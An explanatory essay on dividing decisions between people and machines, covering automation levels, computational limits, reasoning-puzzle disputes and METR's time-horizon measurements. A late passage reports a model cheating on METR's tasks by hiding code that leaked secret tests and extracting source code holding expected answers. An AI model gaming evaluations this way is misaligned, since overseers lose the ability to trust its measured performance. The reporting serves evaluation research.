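# Which decisions machines can be trusted to make, given the limits of their analysis

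## What it means for a machine to make a decision

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make choices that people would otherwise make, or to do part of the work behind those choices. Banks use it to grant or refuse credit. Trading programs place orders without a trader's involvement, and Canadian immigration officials have used automation since 2014 for part of their work on visitor and immigrant applications. The systems range from software checklists to the large neural networks behind current chatbots. Some only sort files for an official, while others make the final decision, including refusals.

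Engineers and psychologists were arguing about how to divide decisions between people and machines before computers could make many of them. In that argument, it is easy to confuse the claim that a machine is good at a task with the claim that it should do the task. Separating the two requires some defined terms, starting with "decision". *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a plan for research on American air traffic control, uses the word for the choice of one course of action from the alternatives open at that moment. A machine can meet that definition whether or not it thinks or intends anything, and a thermostat does. It is more useful to ask which parts of the work the machine does, and whether anyone has to agree before the result takes effect.

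### Four functions and ten levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. In an eye clinic, a camera photographs the retina (acquisition) and software estimates the probability of disease (analysis). A person or a machine then decides that the patient should see a specialist (selection), and the appointment is booked (implementation). A designer can automate each function to a different degree, so a clinic may hand the whole analysis to software and keep the selection for a doctor. A recommendation lies between analysis and selection, because it names an option but leaves the choice open. The paper also warns that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. A doctor who used to study photographs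 now studies the software's estimates, which may call for different skills.

The degrees come from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. It set out a ten-level scale from fully manual to fully autonomous operation. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank were responding to a popular notion of the time that automation was all or nothing. The aviation-safety site SKYbrary has a condensed wording of the scale for air traffic control, and six of the levels are enough here.

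| Level | What the computer does | What a person must do before the action happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Choose an option and carry it out |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation after approval | Approve |
| 6 | Carries out its recommendation after a set time, unless someone vetoes it | Nothing |
| 7 | Chooses, acts and then informs the person | Nothing |
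| 10 | Does the whole task without direction | Nothing |

The important difference is between levels 5 and 6. If nobody responds, the action does not happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, even though the software and its analysis may be identical. Critics complained that the scale didn't help designers choose a level, though *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that the original work was never meant to do so. The scale describes the possible arrangements without recommending one.

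### Decision authority

Decision authority is permission for a choice to take effect without anyone else having to approve it. Machine authority is decision authority that a computer system holds, within limits that people have set, such as refunds up to £50 on orders from the past month. It depends more on the organisation than on the software, since two firms can run the same program while only one lets it issue refunds without approval. Authority also needs a scope, and the natural unit is the decision situation, a class of choices with the same kind of inputs, options, stakes and feedback. Refund requests and account closures for fraud are different decision situations, even if the same program handles both.

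A person with formal authority over a decision may have little real influence on it. If a clerk must approve software's recommendations and gets through 400 files in a seven-hour shift, each file gets 63 seconds. If reading a file properly takes five minutes, the clerk cannot have checked most of them, and in those cases the software's recommendation has in effect been the decision. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, describes the same difficulty in military targeting, where a system can leave every final decision to a person but still multiply the potential targets and cut the time for each from hours to minutes or seconds. The column also mentions reports that Amazon requires junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted code changes. Whether the senior engineer really makes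 the decision depends on how much time and information they are given.

A recommendation can become a decision even when the reviewer isn't rushed. If a program ranks 500 job applications and the recruiter reads only the top 30, the program has rejected the other 470, though nobody recorded a rejection. An official may have no source of facts except the machine's summary. Some offices require a written reason for departing from a recommendation but not for following it. People also tend to accept a machine's output without adequate scrutiny, which is called automation bias. A reasonable rough test of whether the machine is making the decision is whether the outcomes would differ if the person were absent. If a reviewer changes nothing in a thousand cases, the machine may have been right every time, or the reviewer may be approving without looking, and the count alone isn't enough to determine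 which.

### Early attempts to divide the work

The best-known proposal for sharing out tasks is in the 1951 air-traffic report, which ten psychologists wrote under the editorship of Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. Fitts and colleagues credited people with six advantages over the machines of the day:

- detecting very faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising and using flexible procedures
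- storing a great deal of information for years and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively, from examples to a general principle
- exercising judgment

The report listed five strengths of machines: responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely; doing repetitive work; holding information briefly and then erasing it completely; reasoning deductively, including calculation; and doing many things at once. In the report, judgment meant an experienced controller's ability to handle a new kind of emergency by drawing on similar cases.

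*Modeling Human–System Interaction* calls the list obviously out of date because sensors and computers now outperform people in several of its categories. It adds that specialists have not agreed on a replacement, perhaps because machines keep improving. The list is most clearly outdated on pattern perception and induction, since machine learning draws general rules from examples. The list's writers had qualified it on this point, saying they could not foresee what machines people would later build.

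Other parts of the report have lasted better. It described men as, "on the whole," poor monitors, and urged great caution about any design in which a person watches an automatic machine and takes over when it fails. To take over sensibly, a person must know what the traffic is doing and what it was doing shortly before, and people lose track of this during long periods of inactivity. Fitts and colleagues therefore proposed the reverse, in which equipment checks people and stops them from, for instance, assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, noted in his foreword that readers might dispute this and that research could settle it. The report also named considerations that a comparison of abilities leaves out, including cost, training and the loss of manual skill in pilots who rely too much on the autopilot.

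In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Herbert Simon placed decisions on a continuum from programmed to nonprogrammed. A decision is programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and an organisation has a definite procedure for making it. Examples include pricing an ordinary customer's order and restocking office supplies. A decision is nonprogrammed to the extent that it is novel, its structure is unclear, or it is important enough to deserve its own treatment, as with General Eisenhower's decision to launch the D-Day landings, one of Simon's examples. A "program" in this sense can be a clerk's manual as well as software.

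Simon expected computers to take on nonprogrammed decisions too, through heuristic problem-solving, which means searching with rules of thumb where no exact procedure exists. The reading notes *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001* conclude that he was wrong about the long-term impact of computers, as everyone was, and that his errors are still instructive. His distinction is based on whether a procedure exists. It doesn't address whether following the procedure is safe or fair, which also matters for machine authority. Courts decide on pre-trial release every day, often with a standard form, and each decision can lead to someone losing a job or expose someone else to violence.

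### Three kinds of system

A statistical scoring model turns a fixed set of facts about a case into a number. Its builders collect past cases with known outcomes and fit a weight to each fact so that the model reproduces those outcomes as closely as possible. In logistic regression, a common form, the estimated probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a constant plus the sum of each fact multiplied by its weight. For example, with an invented constant of −2 and a weight of 0.8 for each court date missed, a defendant who has missed two dates has z = −0.4, which gives a probability of about 40% of missing the next one. This analysis becomes a choice when someone sets a cut-off above which defendants are detained. The cut-off reflects how many needless detentions a court will accept to prevent one missed hearing, which cannot be worked out from the past cases.

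A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. Training first adjusts the values so that the network predicts a huge amount of text well. Further training then favours answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. To produce a reply, software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. Nobody has to specify the relevant facts beforehand, so one model can handle both a complaint about a kettle and a summary of laboratory results. Many current models write out long working before they answer, which helps with problems that take many steps.

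An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by acting and observing the results. The surrounding software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a database search or a payment system. The model outputs the name of a tool and instructions for using it, and the software runs the tool and returns the result. This cycle repeats until the task ends or a limit stops it. An agent can therefore perform all four functions, from acquisition to implementation. Its authority depends on its permissions. For example, it can at most recommend a refund if its access to the payment system is read-only, and it needs a payment key to issue one.

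### Analytical depth

Analytical depth is the number of reasoning steps a correct decision requires, where each step depends on earlier ones. This dependence makes depth hard because an early mistake can invalidate the steps that rely on it, and extra workers cannot start on the later steps before the earlier ones are finished.

Depth differs from the volume of data. Adding up 1,024 receipts takes 1,023 additions, but the work is shallow because the receipts can be added in pairs, then the subtotals in pairs, giving the total after ten rounds. Fitts and colleagues borrowed a measure of volume from communication theory. Picking out one of N equally likely alternatives takes log₂N bits, so a choice among twenty needs five yes-or-no signals. This measures the information in a message, not the length of the reasoning it will set off. For example, a chess position fits on a postcard, but working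 out whether it is won may take dozens of moves of analysis.

Uncertainty limits decisions in a different way from incomplete analysis. A chess player has every relevant fact in view and lacks only the analysis, whereas someone betting on a fair coin has nothing left to analyze and will still be wrong half the time. Many decisions about people are more like the coin bet. A few facts bear on the outcome, the reasoning from them is short, and much of what will happen depends on events that have not occurred yet, so a machine gains little from being able to reason ten times as deeply.

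Depth is a rough count of reasoning steps, useful for comparing decisions. It can't be exact because what counts as a single step depends on who is reasoning. An expert who remembers a result, for example, can skip the steps that first led to it.

### Four decisions

Approving a refund is the simplest of four decisions that recur below. A customer wants £40 back for a faulty kettle. The inputs are an order record and a message, and the options are to pay, refuse or ask for more information. A written policy covers most cases. The decision takes little analysis, and the shop can correct a wrong refusal the next day by paying. This kind of decision is programmed in Simon's sense, and agents can already carry it out from end to end.

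Diabetes can damage the retina before the patient notices any loss of sight, so clinics photograph the eyes of people with diabetes and refer those with signs of disease to a specialist. Each image contains a great deal of data, but the decision is only whether to refer the patient or screen again later. A specialist can examine the same eye and confirm or correct the decision. Missing a case is more serious than referring someone needlessly, because it may lead to permanent loss of sight rather than an unnecessary appointment and some worry.

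When a court decides whether to release a defendant before trial, it must act on a forecast, mainly of whether the defendant will return for the hearing and whether they will commit an offence in the meantime. The reasoning takes few steps, but the forecast is very uncertain. The court also gets one-sided feedback, because it never learns how a defendant it kept in jail would have behaved if released. A wrong decision may harm the defendant, who has not been convicted of anything, or a stranger.

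Choosing a research direction is the least routine of these decisions. The head of a laboratory must commit a group to one question for perhaps two years. They have to come up with the options themselves, and the case for each depends on a long chain of conjectures about what is true, what the group could show, and what would follow if it succeeded. It may take a decade to learn whether the choice was good, and there is no record of how the alternatives would have turned out.

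Each of these decisions raises the question of what machines can analyse dependably, how deeply, and how consistently over many cases. It also raises the question of whether that ability alone should determine what machines may decide. The 1951 division of tasks by ability tended to support this, though with caveats, while the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in 1976 that some decisions should stay with people even if a machine could make them.

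## Limits that follow from logic and computation

Some limits on what a machine can analyse have been proved mathematically, so faster chips and larger models will not remove them. A problem is undecidable if no method can give the right answer in every case. It is intractable if methods exist but take far too long on large cases. Both terms describe what one general method can do across all cases, so an undecidable or intractable problem can still have many easy cases.

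### The halting problem

The best-known undecidable problem is determining whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever on a particular input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose that one could, and call it H. A programmer could then write a second program, D, that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text. If H's answer is "stops", D enters an endless loop, and if the answer is "runs for ever", D stops. When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong in this case, so a program that is always right cannot exist.

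Henry Rice extended this in 1953 to almost any question about what programs do. No tool can correctly determine, for every possible refund program, whether it could pay out more than £50. A tool can settle the question for many programs, especially those written to be checked, and report "unknown" for the rest. A firm can also avoid the question by setting the limit in the payment system, which then blocks any refund above £50 whatever the program does.

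### Why large problems take so long

A delivery driver with 10 stops can visit them in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders. A computer that tries a billion orders a second finishes almost immediately, but the number of orders grows much faster than the number of stops.

| Stops | Possible orders | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 0.004 seconds |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 77 years |
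| 30 | about 2.7 × 10³² | 8 million billion years |

A computer a million times faster would check every route through 20 stops in about 40 minutes, but would still need more than eight billion years for 30. A better method helps more. A method from 1962 builds up the best route from the best routes through subsets of the stops. It takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps for n stops, so the original machine could solve 30 stops in about 16 minutes, though 60 would still take it some 130,000 years.

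Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n³. The class P contains these problems. The class PSPACE includes P and contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The hardest problems in PSPACE are called "PSPACE-complete", and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give such a method for every problem in PSPACE. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

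### Planning

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) studied the very favourable case where the planner knows every relevant fact and every action has a predictable result. Each fact is either true or false, and each action requires some facts and changes others. Bylander proved that determining whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even if no action has more than two requirements and two effects. Part of the difficulty is that a short description can cover very many situations. Thirty yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion combinations, and even the shortest plan may have to pass through many of them.

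Planning is easy, in the sense that a polynomial method exists, when each action changes a single fact and requires only that certain facts be true. A slightly modified version of stacking toy blocks meets this condition, since a planner can take every stack apart and then build the ones it wants. But nobody knows a polynomial method for finding the shortest plan for the blocks. A decision-maker who will accept any workable plan may therefore have an easy problem even when finding the best plan is intractable.

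Most actions have uncertain results. These are usually modeled as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to one of several states with known probabilities and earns some reward. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best policy is P-complete if the planner can always see the current state. This looks easier than Bylander's problem, which had no uncertainty, only because the input here lists every state separately. A world with a billion states is therefore a problem of size one billion. P-complete problems are also the hardest in P to divide among many processors, so extra computers would most likely not speed up the analysis much.

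Planning becomes PSPACE-complete when the planner sees only signs of the state, as a doctor sees symptoms. The best action can then depend on everything observed so far, and with two possible readings at each step, there are over a million possible histories after 20 steps. A planner can summarise a history as a probability for each possible state, but *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that this does not reduce the number of histories. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that even with unlimited computing beforehand, a planner most likely could not choose the best action quickly at each step.

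These results on partial information assume a fixed number of steps. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proved that the problem is undecidable if the plan may run without limit. No method can always determine whether some plan has, for example, a better than 90% chance of success, even if an approximate answer is acceptable. The theorem matters less in practice because real planners have deadlines. A laboratory with a two-year budget faces a bounded problem, although it may still be intractable.

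Planning is harder for several planners who each see part of the situation than for one. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) gives the example of two robots pushing a box, each relying on its own sensors because stopping to communicate takes time. The paper proves that such problems are NEXP-complete, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. Unlike the PSPACE results, this conclusion doesn't depend on an unproved assumption.

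The proof uses a game with tiles. A random draw assigns each of two agents a square on a grid, and neither can see the other's square. Each agent picks a tile for its own square, and the pair loses a point if the two tiles could not both belong to a pattern that obeys the rules about which tiles can be neighbours. The agents can be sure of not losing a point only if they agreed beforehand on a valid pattern for the whole grid. Forty coin flips are enough to choose both squares from a grid of more than a million, so even a very short game can require the agents to agree on a very large pattern.

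A channel that makes every observation public turns this back into a problem for a single planner, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* The ability to send messages alone may not be enough. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found that communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem they studied, though they also found useful classes that an algorithm can solve optimally in polynomial time. A firm with one agent for refunds and another for fraud checks has good reason to give both the same complete record before either acts.

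### How many steps a language model can take

Most large language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. A layer can process all the words in parallel, but only after the layer below has finished. A model with 100 layers therefore does about 100 rounds of computation for each token, or fragment of text, it outputs, whether the question is easy or hard.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, this prevents a transformer that must answer at once from solving some problems. One example is tracking a ball under five cups through a shuffle of any length. For any fixed number of layers, some shuffles are too long. Their 2025 paper *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that the number of layers only needs to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. A transformer can combine a shuffle's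 moves in pairs, like the receipts in the earlier example, so 1,024 moves take about ten rounds.

Written-out reasoning, or chain of thought, is another way round the limit, because each token the model writes becomes part of its input. A 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens before answering can go through up to 100,000 rounds in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the gain depends on how the number of tokens grows with the input's length. If it grows only logarithmically, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the input, a transformer can track the cups and do any other recognition task that needs a fixed amount of memory. If it grows polynomially, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, so they still could not solve PSPACE-complete planning in general unless P and PSPACE are equal.

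These theorems are about what a network could do with some setting of its adjustable values. Training may not find that setting, as *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* notes about the 2023 result. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) narrows this gap by proving that training can produce reasoning that also works on longer inputs, at least in the simplified cases such proofs cover. Tests of models without written reasoning give a more practical idea of the depth available. *Think Fast* (2026) cites one by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who reported in January 2026 that recent models could link two or three facts without writing out their reasoning, for example to name the capital of the country where an author was born. An operator who turns off written reasoning to save money may therefore have to reduce the model's authority too.

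### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (June 2025) tested how far written reasoning extends in practice. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they gave language models four puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping checkers along a line and restacking blocks. The models had to write out their moves, and a simulator checked each one.

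The team ran 25 attempts at each size and compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. On small puzzles the ordinary versions did as well or better, and on medium ones the reasoning models pulled ahead. Beyond a certain size both fell to almost zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves, but models began to fail at around eight disks, which take 255. Near this point the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning, although most had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm made no real difference. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs" in BLOG@CACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*

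*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, replied that the experiment had penalised models for things other than bad reasoning. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens, and a 13-disk solution takes 82,000, which exceeds the token limit. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, so a model could score zero for not solving an unsolvable puzzle. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the 15-disk solution, they did very well and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

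Lawsen later said that the comment was a joke and full of errors, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Its points about length and solvability still had some merit, and Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to drop Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The collapse remained, and most models failed before nine disks, well within the token limit, as Lawsen acknowledged. He attributed this to models cutting long answers short on purpose, and some outputs did contain remarks to that effect. This explanation fits the revised paper's data less well, since the first wrong move came at around move 40 with eight disks and usually within the first 100 moves with ten.

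A small, steady error rate could account for some of this. If a model gets each move right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it completes T moves with probability pᵀ. At p = 0.99, it has a 73% chance of solving Hanoi with five disks, 8% with eight and about 0.003% with ten. An apparently sudden loss of ability could therefore be the same error rate over more moves. This does not explain why models failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of that puzzle in training. Lawsen adds that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require searching among alternatives.

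The two sides also disagreed about what the test should measure. Lawrence Chan, in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, placed the paper in a 60-year line of claims about the fundamental limits of neural networks, many of which had standard rebuttals. He also asked why anyone should judge a language model without the tools that chatbots already provide, such as a code interpreter. Shojaee and colleagues answered that they wanted to study reasoning, and that a model with tools could reproduce a well-known program. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but an organisation granting authority has a different purpose and should test the system it will run, including its tools.

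The models in the Apple experiment date from early 2025 or before, so the points at which they failed are a poor guide to the largest systems of late 2026. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives a later example from a small model, Qwen3-4B. Its attempt at the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi included an illegal move at step 23 and ended at step 63 with a claim to have finished, although the shortest solution has 127 moves. A simulator would have rejected the answer at once. Few decisions about people or research can be checked with a simulator, so a similar mistake there could go unnoticed.

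### Do provable limits mean that machines should not decide?

Provable limits on machines are a reason to deny them authority over important decisions only if people would do better at the same decisions, and most of these theorems give no reason to think people would. Bylander wrote that "no intelligent creature has the time to perform intractable computations" and presumed the same of robots. A human dispatcher cannot compare 10³² routes either. Some philosophers, notably J. R. Lucas, have argued that human minds escape the limits that logic places on machines. Many logicians dispute this, and even if it were true, a magistrate would be no better at predicting whether a defendant will return to court.

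Even when finding the best answer would take too long in the worst case, a fast method can sometimes guarantee one that is good enough. For round trips where a detour is never shorter than the direct way, Nicos Christofides published a polynomial-time method in 1976 whose routes are never more than one and a half times the shortest possible length. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that for several kinds of planning under partial information, a fast method that is always close to the best is unlikely or impossible. Designers of such systems generally have to give up either the speed or the guarantee. Many will choose speed and test how good the plans usually are, which is also how people judge human planners.

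The theorems justify scepticism about some promises. A supplier cannot truthfully claim that its checker will correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe, and there is good reason to doubt a claim that its planner quickly finds the best plan in every case. The sequential limit on transformers can also justify withholding authority, but only from a particular set-up. A model that must answer immediately may be unfit for a decision that the same model could make with written reasoning, or that an ordinary program could make with less computation.

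Intractability hardly matters for decisions about refunds, eye referrals or pre-trial release, because none of them takes many steps of reasoning. Choosing a research direction comes closest to the hard planning problems, because information is partial, the planning horizon is long and rival groups hide their plans. The head of the laboratory cannot solve that problem exactly either, and relies on experience and rules of thumb. Experiments and track records are needed to determine whether a machine's rules of thumb are better.

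## How long and how open-ended a task present systems can complete

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, publishes the best-known record of how AI systems perform on long tasks. It measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled human would take. Long tasks often need deep analysis, but some do not. For example, checking 96 invoices over eight hours amounts to 96 five-minute tasks.

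### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's researchers set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They collected tasks from software engineering and research, ranging from a few seconds' work to many hours, and timed people with relevant expertise on them. AI agents then attempted the same tasks, a program scored the results, and the researchers fitted a curve to the success rates:

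p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time t. The 50% horizon is h, since (t/h)^b equals 1 when t = h, which makes p equal to 1/2. The exponent b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When b is 1, doubling the length of a task doubles the odds of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding). This is the same logistic curve as in the pre-trial scoring example, with z = b × ln(h/t).

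A horizon of 16 hours means that a system completes about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. The system itself may need far less time. People often misread the figure as meaning that the system can work unattended for 16 hours, or that it can complete every shorter task.

### From 50% to 99%

An organisation that gives a machine authority usually needs a success rate well above 50%. The horizons at two success rates determine the curve, which then gives the horizon at any other rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at 16 hours or more. Suppose the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours and the 80% horizon is 3.1 hours. The formula sets the odds of failure on a task of t hours equal to (t/16)^b. At 80% success those odds are one to four, so (3.1/16)^b = 0.25 and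 b is about 0.84. At 99% they are one to 99, and solving (t/16)^0.84 = 1/99 gives a horizon of roughly 4 minutes.

The technology writer Ramez Naam puts the same model's 80% horizon at 4 hours in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. That figure makes b exactly 1 and the 99% horizon nearly 10 minutes.

| Success rate | Task length if the 80% horizon is 3.1 hours | Task length if the 80% horizon is 4 hours |
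|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 4 hours |
| 90% | 71 minutes | 107 minutes |
| 95% | 29 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 16 seconds | 58 seconds |

Every row from 90% down is an extrapolation. The 16-hour figure is also a lower bound. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed at 3.1 hours, the fitted curve would be flatter and the 99% horizon would drop to about 50 seconds, even though being better at long tasks should not make a system worse at short ones. The formula summarizes success rates reasonably well near the ones METR measured, but it is a weak basis for promising 99% reliability.

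Even so, the table suggests that a system rated at "16 hours" still fails at some short tasks. A clerk might take four minutes to handle the kettle refund. The curve comes mainly from software tasks and may not hold for refunds, but if it did, the system would get about 100 wrong in a shop with 10,000 such requests a year.

The curve also doesn't show why longer tasks fail more often. Suppose a system's risk of failure per hour, λ, is constant within each task but varies between tasks. It then completes t hours of a task with probability e^(−λt). If λ follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/h, the average success rate is exactly 1/(1 + t/h), which is METR's curve with b = 1. A system whose risk of failure falls as it gets further into a task could produce the same curve. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a re-analysis of METR's public data, concludes that one can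 distinguish these cases by running the same task repeatedly, but not from horizon curves. Its estimates assume that the spread of difficulty among tasks is the same at every length, which is easy to doubt.

An 80% success rate could mean that every task has a one-in-five chance of going wrong, or that the system always fails on the same fifth of tasks. In the second case, a firm can assign those tasks to people once it has learned to recognise them, which it can't do when failures are random.

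### How fast the horizon has grown

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. METR (2026) published revised estimates for 14 later models in January 2026. The table gives the estimates for four of them, with Lee's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in the last row.

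| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

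The intervals widen because a good estimate needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few tasks hard enough to set an upper bound. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy."

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its January figures give a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Some of that apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. METR had enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the older suite gives 165 and 109 days for the same two periods. The revision alone raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. The human times are also less certain for the longest tasks, because METR had timed people on only five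 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question whether a doubling means the same thing at every length. They recalculated the horizons of 26 systems on the 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that a task gets harder for machines in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption, estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solve it, and fitted a flexible curve. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs at a fairly steady rate. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

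If they are right, much of the jump from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was easier than METR's chart suggests, and the growth from one hour to twelve was harder to achieve. This counts against the view that the recent gains are mostly an effect of METR's scale. It also weakens the 4-minute estimate above, because if tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for a machine, the length at which success drops below 99% could be almost anywhere between them.

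It has also become harder to decide what counts as a success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had evaluated on the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a flaw in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. The same ambiguity would arise in a workplace that judged an agent only by whether its output passed an automatic check.

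METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. The update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), also says in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than those in the old one, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models remain weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding.

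### What a scored task leaves out

METR measures time horizons on tasks that a program can score. Lee describes these tasks as well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Lee contrasts them with ordinary work, where it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal can change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether machines will soon replace knowledge workers. He relies partly on differences METR itself had listed between its tasks and real work. Automatic scoring restricts the form of an answer, which reduces the need for value judgments. None of the tasks involves other agents who might cooperate or compete. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few carry a severe penalty for a single mistake. Witkin also objects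 that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample drawn from its researchers' peers.

The last objection affects the vertical scale of the chart more than its slope. If the people in the sample took twice as long as typical professionals on tasks of every length, every horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The lack of realism is more serious for decisions about authority, though how serious depends on the decision. A refund agent works from a written policy, and a wrong refund costs £40. The head of a laboratory has to decide what the task is, while other groups compete for the same result and two years of salaries come out of a limited budget. On every difference METR lists, choosing a research direction falls on the side that the original suite hardly tested.

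The time horizon still gives some idea of what a system cannot yet do, because a system that fails at well-defined eight-hour programming tasks is unlikely to manage badly defined ones. The method also ranks models in an order that matches most people's experience of them. It gives much less indication of how far success on scored tasks carries over to other tasks.

### Tasks that need judgment

There is reason to expect present systems to do better on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones. Reinforcement learning, the further training that favours highly rated answers, works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check an answer immediately and with little effort. It is harder to apply when nobody can say exactly what counts as success or when confirmation takes years. Newsroom America gives the choice of a new research direction as an example.

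METR's November update included two tasks of this kind. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. A program cannot do the scoring, because a test can run perfectly and still measure something that nobody needs to know. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But the same article reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

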